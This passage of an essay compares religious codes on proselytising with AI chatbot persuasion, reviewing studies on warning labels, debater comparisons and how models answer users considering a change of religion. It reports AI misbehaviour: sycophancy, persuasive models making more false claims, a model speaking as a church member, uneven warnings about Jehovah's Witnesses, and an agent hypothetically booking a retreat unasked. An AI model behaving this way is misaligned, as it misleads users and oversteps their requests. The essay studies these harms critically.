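If a general warning works as well as a specific one, it may work by making people suspicious. Suspicion helps people resist a manipulative chatbot, but it could also make them resist one that has good evidence about vaccines. Orchinik and Rand recognise this problem and want warnings that make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. The religious rule has an advantage here because it requires a particular persuader to disclose a particular aim. A notice under every chatbot that any AI might manipulate you would soon become as familiar as a cookie banner, and it would give you no information about the conversation you are having.

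Warnings seem to work less well when the influence isn't a political argument. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on chatbots that told users what they wanted to hear about their personal lives. A plain AI label had no effect. Labels that described the sycophancy and its effects changed how people saw the chatbot, but did not reliably make them less likely to accept its advice. One possible explanation in the paper is that sycophancy works by making people feel understood, and a warning doesn't take that feeling away.

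*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments in which AI models steered a total of 2,012 participants towards sponsored products. Labels like those online shops already use did not make the steering visible enough. A shopper can learn from a "sponsored" tag that a seller paid for a product's placement, but not how the chatbot persuaded her to pass over a cheaper one.

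| What people learned | Study | Effect on the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the message | Gallegos and colleagues | No significant change |
| They were talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No meaningful change |
| The chatbot's aim and instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Fell by about half |
| AI models can be told to persuade and may be selective | Orchinik and Rand | Fell by about half |
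| The chatbot is sycophantic, and what that can do | *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* | No reliable change |

Despite these results, there is still a point in telling people that they are talking to an AI. The rule exists mainly so that people can walk away, and persuasion experiments rarely let them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two exchanges with the chatbot and acknowledge that they couldn't measure how many people would have refused the conversation. Molko wanted to know who the recruiters were so that he could decide whether to have dinner with them, rather than to better resist their lectures.

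### More claims, more errors

A persuader who has been open about identity and purpose can still say false things. The largest study of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, which covers 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It tested eight ways of instructing a model to persuade, including storytelling and appeals to a person's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

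The researchers also counted checkable claims and had an AI model with web search rate their accuracy, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Each additional claim went with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But the instruction to use facts and evidence made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims with other instructions |
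|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Training can have a similar effect. When the researchers added a system that picked whichever reply it predicted would be most persuasive, open-source models became more persuasive and slightly less accurate. They estimated that an AI built to be as persuasive as possible would have an effect of 15.9 points and make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to the stronger persuader would hear about fifteen accurate claims and six or seven inaccurate ones, compared with about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one in the average conversation.

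The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". This suggests that developers could remove many of the falsehoods without losing much persuasive power. But a developer who rewards a model only for changing minds may get falsehoods without asking for them.

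In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in elections. Their chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points.

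The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so openness about the aim didn't prevent persuasion. The chatbots relied mostly on relevant facts and evidence, but those supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite explicit instructions to be truthful. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know".

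This is a problem for any rule that relies on disclosure. A campaign could truthfully announce its chatbot's aim and publish all its instructions, including the one to be accurate, and voters would still hear more falsehoods from one side. The campaign might not know this was happening. The codes' rule against false witness assumes that a preacher could have checked what he said about his neighbours' religion. With a chatbot, the developer and operator must have the duty to check, before the conversation and not just after a complaint.

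### AI against champion debaters

Listeners are poorly placed to check what a persuader tells them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed up earlier research with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters.

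The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage disappeared. It then did about as well as debaters who had spent another eight hours training against it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and whether listeners felt that the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. A voter who feels well informed after such a conversation therefore has no good way to tell whether she is.

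When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Given these results, the religious rule on reflection time could also apply to chatbots. A user who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes has hardly any time to consider each one. Shorter and slower replies might help, though they would irritate someone who has asked for a thorough explanation. A sensible compromise would be to limit reply length and speed only for chatbots that are trying to change the user's mind.

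### True facts on one side

A persuader can get every fact right and still be unfair. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages by hand before anyone read them. By design, the messages argued for only one side. All of them, including those with an AI label, moved readers by nearly ten points.

The International Religious Liberty Association's rule about comparing ideals with ideals addresses this problem. A preacher would break it by comparing his own religion's ideals with another religion's failures. Even if his facts were accurate and he had given his name and purpose, his listeners would come away with a false picture of the other religion.

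Disclosing the aim helps a little, because it gives people a reason to wonder what the persuader has left out, but it doesn't tell them what that is. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, still moved 6.3 points towards its position. Some of them may have moved for good reasons, since disclosing an aim doesn't make an argument bad.

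Presenting facts selectively isn't always wrong, either. A barrister can present one side of a case without being dishonest, because the court will also hear from her opponent. A conversation with a chatbot has no opponent, so how much balance the chatbot should give its users depends on what they have reason to expect. A chatbot that tells users it is a church's Bible tutor can argue for Christianity. A general-purpose assistant has less excuse for being selective, because people who ask it which party has the better housing policy usually think they are getting an overall assessment.

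Even the Bible tutor should describe other religions in terms that their followers would accept. Testers could ask it what Muslims believe about Jesus, or how a Muslim might answer an argument it has just made, and then have several Muslims judge whether the replies describe their views fairly. They would not have to agree with what the tutor teaches about God to judge this.

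## What do chatbots say to people thinking of changing religion?

ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week, according to OpenAI figures in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026) adds that 45% concern Islam and 34% Christianity. Most people asking probably want information rather than a new religion. About half the questions on Christianity are attempts to understand the Bible, according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*. But even if only one request in a thousand came from someone thinking of converting, that would be 70,000 a week. Unlike users of a church's Bible tutor, these people have no reason to expect the chatbot to favour any religion.

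### Twenty models, fourteen categories

Israelsen and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models favour some religions. They wrote a short message from an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn towards another, and wanted the model's thoughts. They filled in the two religions from fourteen categories: Catholics, evangelical Protestants, mainline Protestants, Sunni Muslims, Shia Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists, Sikhs, Jews, Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints (Mormons), Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. Counting each direction separately, that makes 182 possible moves. They put all of them to 20 models and collected 3,640 answers.

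OpenAI's GPT 5.4 then rated each answer from 1, for strongly discouraging the move, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. Six people independently rated 28 of the answers, and GPT 5.4's ratings were within one point of theirs 88% of the time. That is good agreement, but the check covered fewer than 1% of the answers. The raters, who seem to have come from the research group, knew they were looking for bias, and GPT 5.4 had been told the same. GPT 5.4 was also one of the 20 models, so it rated its own answers.

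In one odd result from the check, GPT 5.4 rated answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.8 points higher than people did. Israelsen and colleagues attribute this to Gemini's tendency to tell users they can combine two faiths, which they say people found more encouraging than GPT 5.4 did. But that would make GPT 5.4's ratings lower than people's. The sample scores they print confirm that GPT 5.4's ratings were higher, so the explanation must be wrong.

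### Two ways to score a model

For each religion, Israelsen and colleagues averaged a model's ratings for moves into it (J, for joining) and for moves out of it (L, for leaving). They then calculated two numbers for the model:

- Supportiveness = the average, across all religions, of J + L − 8
- Asymmetry = the average, across all religions, of |J − L|

The 8 is twice the midpoint of the rating scale, so a model that is neutral about every move has a supportiveness of 0. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts.

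Suppose there were only two religions, A and B, and a model's answers rated 3 for moving from A to B and 5 for moving from B to A. For A, J is 5 and L is 3. For B, J is 3 and L is 5. J + L − 8 comes to 0 for both, so supportiveness is 0. The gap between J and L is 2 for both, so asymmetry is 2. On average this model looks neutral, yet it steers everyone towards A. Two other invented models show what the scores can hide:

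| Invented model | A to B | B to A | Supportiveness | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Urges everyone to convert | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Urges everyone to be careful | 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

A perfectly symmetric model may therefore still give very bad advice. The asymmetry score can also miss favouritism. If a model preferred religion A to B, B to C and C to A by equal amounts, each religion's gains and losses would cancel out and the score would be zero.

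### Whom the models encouraged

Every model had some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had by far the strongest. Anthropic's Claude models tended to discourage people from changing religion, while all the others tended to encourage it. The researchers suggest that the encouragement may reflect sycophancy, since the user has already said which way they are leaning.

All 20 models favoured joining the Catholic Church over leaving it, and all 20 favoured leaving the Jehovah's Witnesses over joining them. The odds that a model would encourage a Witness to leave were 58% higher than for a Catholic, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join the Witnesses were 67% lower than for the Catholic Church. On average, the models also favoured the Bahá'í and Sikh faiths and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism.

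The averages hide a lot of disagreement between models, though. Buddhism came out almost even overall because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two Chinese models did not. There was no broad agreement among the models on nine of the fourteen categories. In other kinds of test, models have favoured other religions. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a paper on AI financial advice, describes earlier research in which Christianity usually won simulated debates between religions and models treated Hinduism more favourably than Islam. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that AI models in general are pro-Catholic, even though Grok's advice to a Buddhist might reasonably give that impression.

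Grok told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that it was "brave to listen" to the feeling, which might be "what Christians call grace". It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that many people who make that move are reacting to boredom, scandals or a rigid upbringing, and warned against "spiritual tourism". Grok mentioned the scandals only as a bad reason for leaving the Catholic Church, and not to the Buddhist who was thinking of joining it.

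Israelsen and colleagues write that they never found a model actively advocating religious change, but an answer they print from the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.1 seems to contradict this. When an agnostic said they felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, DeepSeek replied as if it were a member of the church, saying "we believe in continuing revelation". It suggested that the Holy Spirit might be inviting the user and encouraged them to follow the pull "with an open heart". A human missionary could say all this honestly, but a chatbot that says "we" claims a faith it doesn't have, as the fake monks on social media do.

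### Who did the research, and what it leaves out

Five of the six researchers work at Brigham Young University (BYU), which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The sixth works at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the study. They are part of a consortium with Baylor University (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva University (Jewish), as America Magazine (2026) notes. The idea for the consortium came from the church, according to Sinai and Synapses, which interviewed the consortium's academic lead, David Wingate, on its podcast. A senior church leader gave the keynote address at the launch, according to BYU.

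The results don't look self-serving, even though a church that sends out missionaries has an obvious interest in how chatbots treat converts. Jehovah's Witnesses have the strongest grounds for complaint, and they compete with the Latter-day Saints for converts at many of the same homes.

The test's narrowness is a bigger problem. Each model received a single message, with no other information about the user, and the conversation ended after its first reply. In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the wording, for instance by saying that the user had already decided or that their family would support them. This changed the ratings somewhat but didn't drastically change how the religions compared. The researchers did not test other languages or measure whether the answers affected anyone. Wingate said in the interview that he had not yet rerun the consortium's tests on newer models.

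Real conversations may go differently from a first reply. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall but in 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rate of any subject. Across all subjects, the rate was twice as high when users pushed back. Spirituality covers far more than conversion, and the grader may have made mistakes. Still, if Claude first cautions a woman about becoming a Sikh, it might answer much more warmly after she tells it that it has misunderstood her. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

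### "Don't rush"

A chatbot can nominally follow the religious codes' rule on reflection time just by telling people not to rush. Grok told both the Catholic and the Buddhist this, but its suggestions would have both spend much of the waiting period learning about Catholicism. It advised the Catholic to deepen their Catholic practice and read serious Catholic theology, as well as study Buddhist texts. It advised the Buddhist to read the Gospels, attend Mass and find a good priest.

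So a tester needs to check more than whether a chatbot says "take your time." The tester could compare its advice on switching between two religions in each direction, and fail it if it advises one user to hear from both communities and the other to hear from only one. Someone thinking of leaving a religion should get the same chance to reflect as someone thinking of joining, since people who join one religion are often leaving another. If the user returns a week later with an unrelated question, the chatbot should not ask whether they have decided.

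Answers that urged careful reflection tended to get lower scores on the rating scale, so a model that followed the codes faithfully could look as if it disapproved of conversion. This may explain some of Claude's apparent discouragement, which resembles the rabbis' practice of putting the difficulties to a would-be convert first. But some of it went beyond urging reflection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Catholic that many people romanticise Buddhism, and asked whether the attraction might really be dissatisfaction with something else. A Buddhist teacher could fairly ask whether Claude examines motives as closely when a Buddhist is thinking of becoming Catholic.

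Elmer Thiessen's criteria for ethical evangelism include the golden rule, which makes symmetry attractive as a test of fairness. Under this rule, a church that wants its converts treated as thoughtful adults must treat people who leave it the same way. A tester can apply the rule to a chatbot by swapping the religion a user is thinking of leaving with the one they are thinking of joining, without needing to know which is true.

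### Fair warning or bias?

The Jehovah's Witnesses are the hardest case for symmetry. When a Jewish user felt drawn to them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed failed predictions of the end of the world, pressure not to read outside criticism, and the shunning of former members. It told another user that refusing blood transfusions had caused deaths. Someone about to join would surely want to know these things, and a good friend who knew them would mention them.

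Wingate calls the uneven treatment unfair. In his interview with Sinai and Synapses, he pointed out that anyone could list grievances about any religion. He thinks a model could defensibly be cautious about all conversions or supportive of all of them, but not cautious about some and supportive of others. Yet when the interviewer raised Scientology, which many Americans regard as a cult, he said that being honest about a controversial religion includes acknowledging the controversy. These views are difficult to reconcile, because an honest account of two groups will contain more warnings about one of them if it does more harm.

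Israelsen and colleagues are more careful than Wingate and don't call every asymmetry a bias. Some religions demand more of converts than others, and some don't accept them at all. Converting can also be more dangerous in one direction than the other. An Iranian asylum seeker who becomes a Christian may be at risk if Norway sends him home, whereas a Norwegian who becomes a Muslim faces no comparable danger from his government. The two men therefore need different answers from a chatbot.

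A better test would apply the same standard to a practice whichever group follows it. If Claude warns people about shunning among Jehovah's Witnesses, it should also warn about any other community that cuts off people who leave. It should emphasize facts that affect the decision, particularly losses that are hard to reverse, and report how the group answers its critics. By this standard, the warning about shunning is fair, but Claude's remark that the Witnesses would see the user's Jewish background as "essentially worthless" is unfair because it attributes contempt to millions of people without evidence.

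An answer that describes the Witnesses by their failures and the Catholic Church by its contemplative prayer also breaks the International Religious Liberty Association's rule that ideals should be compared with ideals. Developers could fix this by deleting the warnings about the Witnesses or by adding the missing warnings about other groups. Adding warnings seems much better. Deleting those about the Witnesses would leave out the testimony of former members, which Richard Dowhower accused Thiessen of neglecting, and would raise a model's symmetry score by leaving its users less informed.

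The reason the Witnesses fare so badly is uncertain. Wingate guesses that models were trained on a lot of hostile online commentary about them, and that nobody at the AI companies checked for the effect. Developers did work on hostility to Jews and Muslims after researchers exposed it. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abid and colleagues, in which 66% of GPT-3's completions of a sentence about Muslims mentioned violence. If Wingate is right, a religion's treatment depends partly on whether anyone has complained on its behalf, which is a poor way to ensure fairness to small groups.

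### When religion doesn't come up

A chatbot can also influence people's religion by never mentioning it. In a companion study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions to 27 models. None of the questions was directly about religion, but they covered topics such as how to practise forgiveness or save a marriage after infidelity. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned any religion, religious practice or religious leader.

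The researchers also asked 1,125 American adults to rate how much they would expect religion in the answers to ten questions each. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), people expected it 45% to 59% of the time, depending on the subject, while the models mentioned it 5% to 16% of the time.

That gap is partly a product of the method. Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. They also asked people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people", not one with a chatbot. Someone may well expect a neighbour to mention God without wanting the same from ChatGPT. The researchers faulted GPT 5.4 for answering "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and not discussing creation narratives. They print another answer as an example of silence on religion, though it suggests talking to a "spiritual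 advisor".

Even so, the models do readily send people to friends and therapists but seldom to a priest or an imam. Wingate's best argument for changing this is that religious communities offer company. A grieving man who belongs to a mosque has people nearby who would sit with him, so a chatbot that doesn't mention them gives him worse advice.

The codes don't oblige anyone to bring up religion, and British doctors have to wait until a patient shows they would welcome it. But a chatbot that lists an imam among the people who could help is hardly preaching, and a nurse may likewise mention that the hospital has a chaplain. Wingate would go slightly further and have the model offer to explore religious perspectives. That seems acceptable if the offer is brief and favours no religion, and if the model doesn't repeat it after the user ignores it. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention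 of religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles for their models, so the models' present silence about it may not be deliberate.

### Chatbots with a declared faith

People who want a religious answer can use a chatbot built to give one. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, which Raza Merchant founded and built around the sources and scholarship of Shia Islam. Merchant thought general-purpose models had plenty of information about Islam but often lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. He designed hyder.ai to show where scholars legitimately disagree, rather than present one ruling as binding on everyone.

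Users of such a chatbot know which religion it represents, but they may not know who decided what it presents as that religion's teaching. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, asks how a group that trains such a model will shape the way users understand the faith. Newcomers are especially exposed to this influence because they can't yet tell a central belief from the preference of whoever chose the sources.

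Israelsen and colleagues tested only general-purpose models. Their symmetry test would not suit hyder.ai, because a Shia chatbot can't reasonably be expected to respond as favorably to a user leaving Islam as to one joining. Under the codes, though, it should still accept the user's decision. A tester could pose as a lifelong Shia who feels drawn to Christianity, and check whether the chatbot describes Christianity fairly, avoids shaming the user, and says where to hear from Christians. The same tester should then ask a Christian chatbot about becoming a Muslim.

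### AI as an evangelist's assistant

Some Christians want to use AI to win converts. Pope Leo XIV told a conference in Rome in November 2025 that AI should support the church's mission (Catholic News Service, *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI*). Huizinga (2025) wrote *The Use of AI in Proclamation Evangelism* for the Lausanne Movement, the evangelical network associated with the 1974 Lausanne Covenant. She suggests that AI could translate scripture, adapt biblical material to local cultures, take over paperwork, and warn missionaries of threats in hostile countries.

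Huizinga doesn't want AI to replace evangelists. She argues that God sends human beings to preach, and that evangelism involves testimony about "lived experience" with Jesus, which a machine doesn't have. By her standard, DeepSeek's answer to the agnostic was counterfeit evangelism. Christian Today's *Evangelicals consider AI's role in the Great Commission* quotes a related Lausanne principle that Christians can't assign moral agency to machines and must take responsibility for the technology they use. A mission that accepted this principle could not blame its software for a misleading answer.

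Huizinga's list includes the suggestion that algorithms could place the gospel in the social media feeds of target audiences, but she does not discuss how the algorithms should choose those audiences. The idea needs more caution than she gives it, because an algorithm told to find the people most likely to respond might well pick out the recently bereaved and the lonely. The missionaries would then be exploiting need, perhaps unknowingly, since nobody would have told the software to look for grief. A mission could reduce the risk if it chose its audience by language or region and barred the system from using signs of distress.

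Stories of conversion through chatbots have begun to appear. Evangelicals Now's *Woman finds faith through Chat-GPT* describes a young woman it calls Alisha, who asked ChatGPT what different religions teach about assurance while she was going through a "difficult patch". She later came to faith in Jesus. The story comes from the International Fellowship of Evangelical Students, which welcomes such news. This anecdote can't show whether ChatGPT steered her, informed her, or was simply available when she was already looking. Christian newspapers are also unlikely to hear from people who asked the same question and became Muslims.

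## Does it matter that the persuader is a machine?

The European Court of Human Rights confirmed that Minos Kokkinakis had a human right to talk about his faith on a doorstep in Crete. No court has found that ChatGPT had such a right when it told Alisha what different religions teach about assurance. This could weaken the comparison with missionaries, because the religious codes weigh a speaker's rights against a listener's. If the speaker had no rights to weigh, a government might restrict what chatbots say about religion and politics however it liked.

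### Whose freedom of speech?

In May 2025, an American judge came close to deciding whether it matters that the persuader is a machine. Megan Garcia was suing Character Technologies, whose companion chatbot had talked with her 14-year-old son for months before he killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech gave its users a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but declined for the time being to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeal court has reviewed her decision (Dobson Santiago, *The Listener's First Amendment*, 2026).

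One argument against protecting chatbots' speech is that they don't mean anything by their words. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites researchers who in 2021 described language models as stitching together likely sequences of words without any intent to communicate.

Dobson Santiago replies that listeners have rights of their own, whatever the speaker is. In 1965, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to request delivery of foreign communist propaganda in order to receive it. The Court relied on the rights of the people who wanted to read it, although the foreign governments that sent it may have had none. Another court held that Blackie the Talking Cat had no right to free speech, but its ruling left open whether people had a right to hear the cat.

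In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) adds that developers make protected choices of their own when they select training data and set guardrails. He works for NetChoice, a technology industry group, but at a September 2026 panel (Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, 2026) he deliberately put the companies' rights third, after people's rights to receive information and to use tools for speech. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology agreed with him that robots have no First Amendment rights but users do. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought only some of what developers do is expressive.

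In *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, Stanger and Schneier (2026) accuse companies of claiming legal protection for their AI systems' output while denying responsibility for it. Elon Musk's xAI told a court that Grok's outputs were protected speech, but when Grok praised Hitler, the company blamed a code update. Air Canada argued before a tribunal that its chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions. Stanger and Schneier would make companies liable for what their systems produce, unless a human adopts the output as their own.

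The listeners' argument is strong enough to rule out a ban on whole subjects, because a user who wants to hear the case for Islam loses something if the state forbids chatbots to make it. The argument is much weaker against rules on disclosure and pressure. Making the chatbot tell her who is paying for the conversation takes nothing away from her. EFF, an American digital rights group, gives another reason to protect topics: without any protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

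A church with its own chatbot has a stronger claim to be exercising religion than the developer of a general-purpose assistant, because it can present the chatbot's preaching as its own. But it should then take responsibility for that preaching, including any falsehoods, and not blame the software.

### A persuader with nothing to believe

Missionaries usually believe what they preach. Heesen points out that people expect a speaker to mean what she says, whereas an AI system only calculates a probable answer. McKenna's *Sophistry on Steroids?* compares chatbots with the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught people to argue for any conclusion. ChatGPT will argue that eating meat is wrong and then, if asked, that it is acceptable.

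McKenna doubts that this indifference is always a fault, because people often lie when they have a stake in what others believe. Molko's recruiters may have deceived him because they sincerely believed they were saving him. Whether persuasion was acceptable under the codes never depended on the persuader's sincerity, so the codes are still relevant to a persuader that lacks belief.

The company behind a chatbot does have intentions, and McKenna applies the definition of rational persuasion to the company instead of the machine. On this account, a company rationally persuades someone if it meets four conditions:

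- It uses the technology to bring about a change of attitude.
- It does so by giving the person reasons.
- The person changes their attitude because of those reasons.
- The company intends all of this.

A company often won't know which attitude its chatbot is encouraging or what reasons it is giving. McKenna suggests that it might be enough for the company to intend that people adopt some attitude for some reasons. That seems too generous, since a church would be careless if it sent out preachers without knowing what they would preach.

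Missionaries may be persuaded by the people they try to convert. The Christian-Muslim statement of 1976 affirmed a right "to convince or to be convinced". Stanger and Schneier argue that free speech presumes a speaker whom others can persuade or shame. A chatbot may concede quickly, but its concession normally ends with the conversation, and the next user gets the original argument. The best reply is that a developer can correct the model for everyone, which has a wider effect than changing one missionary's mind, but only if the developer learns of the flaw and is willing to act on it.

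### Knocking and being asked

A missionary usually starts the conversation, whereas people usually go to a chatbot with a question. This makes the chatbot less intrusive, but people who come for advice may also be less wary than a householder who knows that the stranger at the door wants something.

The difference is also shrinking, because personal AI agents can act without waiting for a question. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that by 1 October 2026, OpenAI had begun rolling out Dots, a system of autonomous AI agents, in ChatGPT. Burtell and Woodside anticipated this in *Artificial Influence*, observing that a doctor who wants a patient to exercise may not see them again for months, but an AI system can check in as often as it takes to persuade them.

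Suppose an agent that manages a lapsed Catholic's calendar notices a free Sunday morning and suggests Mass. He asked the agent only to arrange his appointments. The agent should follow the rule for British doctors and leave religion alone until he raises it. If he has asked for a reminder to pray at noon, the agent should send one.

Agents can also act on a user's behalf. If this one booked him a place on a retreat without asking, its developer could not rely much on the case for protecting speech. At the September panel, Ruane raised the similar problem of an agent that buys the wrong airline tickets.

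### One model and millions of listeners

Political campaigns need volunteers to knock on doors. Burtell and Woodside warn that AI could reach millions of listeners directly with almost no people involved, perhaps changing opinion faster than political institutions can cope with. Replacing volunteers would also remove a safeguard, because they can refuse to deliver a message they dislike.

They also worry that people's beliefs could become highly correlated with those of the machines, and so depend on the few people who run them. Suppose 10,000 missionaries each have a slant that pushes listeners one way or the other on a 100-point scale. The slants average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the slants are independent and each missionary meets the same number of people, the average push across all listeners will typically be about 5/√10,000, or 0.05 points. A single model with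 a slant of 5 points would push everyone 5 points in the same direction.

Real missionaries are less independent than this because those from one church teach the same creed, though missionaries from other churches promote different ones. Competition between AI companies may provide less variety than one would hope, since all 20 models that Israelsen and colleagues tested favoured joining the Catholic Church over leaving it.

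### New in kind, or only in scale?

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2024) classes "hypersuasion", AI's pervasive ability to shape people's choices and limit their capacity to decide freely, as an unprecedented problem rather than an old one that AI makes worse. But many of his examples, such as selecting the news people see or suggesting their next film, involve recommendation systems that predate today's chatbots, and editors and censors selected news long before that. These examples are better evidence that AI has increased the scale of persuasion than that it has created a new kind.

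McKenna, replying to an earlier paper by Floridi, considers Floridi's position alarmist because political persuasion usually has small effects and people are fairly good at noticing when someone doesn't have their interests at heart. He worries instead about the quantity of arguments that AI can produce and the small number of companies able to produce them. These companies could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments a society draws on when it debates. This could happen even if every argument were honest and the companies meant well.

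McKenna relied on evidence that AI was roughly as persuasive as people, but AI has since beaten champion debaters. That advantage disappeared when researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human responses. Quantity therefore seems to matter within a single conversation as well as across society. This supports McKenna's focus on quantity, but not the reassurance that AI is only about as persuasive as a person.

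Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive skill doesn't guarantee an audience, and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cautions that long, information-rich conversations may be hard to bring about outside a study. This is an obstacle for a campaign with an unknown chatbot, but much less of one for the developer of a popular assistant, whose users already ask it questions.

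*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* offers a better argument that something new is happening. Normally, a convincing argument gives you some reason to believe its conclusion, partly because it is harder to argue well for something false. If machines could argue superbly for anything, true or false, a convincing argument would give you much less reason to believe its conclusion. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. It weakens the link between the evidence and the conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false, just as learning that a thermometer is faulty gives you less reason to trust its reading.

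If AI becomes extremely persuasive without being reliably truthful, people could have less reason to trust convincing arguments, even from other people, since they may not know whether an argument originally came from an AI. An honest preacher would then find it harder to give anyone a good reason to believe. Dishonest missionaries have not had quite that effect, however many there have been. But people can still check claims against other sources.

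Avoiding AI altogether also has risks. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a dilemma in which people may be overwhelmed by complex decisions without AI's help, but if they accept that help, they may lose their autonomy to whoever frames the choices. He proposes systems that support decentralised truth-seeking instead of centralised rhetoric.

The change of scale is reason enough for rules on AI persuasion to require checking for slant across thousands of conversations, which the religious codes do not require.

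### What machines make easier

The same uniformity makes a chatbot easier to examine than a missionary. A tester can ask it the same question a thousand times, changing only the user's stated religion. Developers can keep exact records and correct the chatbot for every user at once, while a church would have to retrain its missionaries one by one. A developer can also decide not to seek converts, which a missionary church could not do without giving up its purpose.

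Burtell and Woodside caution against assuming that machines are easier to control than people. People have had thousands of years to learn how to restrain each other through laws, social norms and markets. Developers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, so they can't simply insert honesty. DeepMind's Gemini used some manipulative cues even when nobody had told it to. A model with no interest in winning converts can still be biased, as the uneven advice about changing religion showed.

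Keeping records also creates a privacy risk. Heesen lists spiritual conversations among those that can expose very personal data to commercial exploitation. A priest doesn't keep a transcript of each confession. Testers who pose as users can learn much of what they need without reading anyone's private conversations, but they may miss what happens in a relationship that lasts for months.

### Would another model work better?

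The lonely man whose companion chatbot makes questioning its politics feel like a betrayal is a useful test for the alternatives.

Doctors, like chatbots, often know far more than the people they advise, which makes medical consent an attractive model. It would give the man a right to know what he was agreeing to and to withdraw at any time. But informed consent is harder to get for persuasion than for surgery, because it is hard to describe an argument fully without making it. His agreement on the first day would also be little evidence that he still agreed freely in the third month, when withdrawing would mean losing a friend. And doctors and patients broadly agree that the aim is health, while people don't agree on the aim in politics or religion.

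The idea that manipulation lies on a continuum between persuasion and coercion comes from debates about advertising and medical interventions, according to Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation*. The paper objects that both ends are contested, so the space between them is unclear. Borrowing the idea from medicine would therefore not avoid the difficulty that Elmer Thiessen met.

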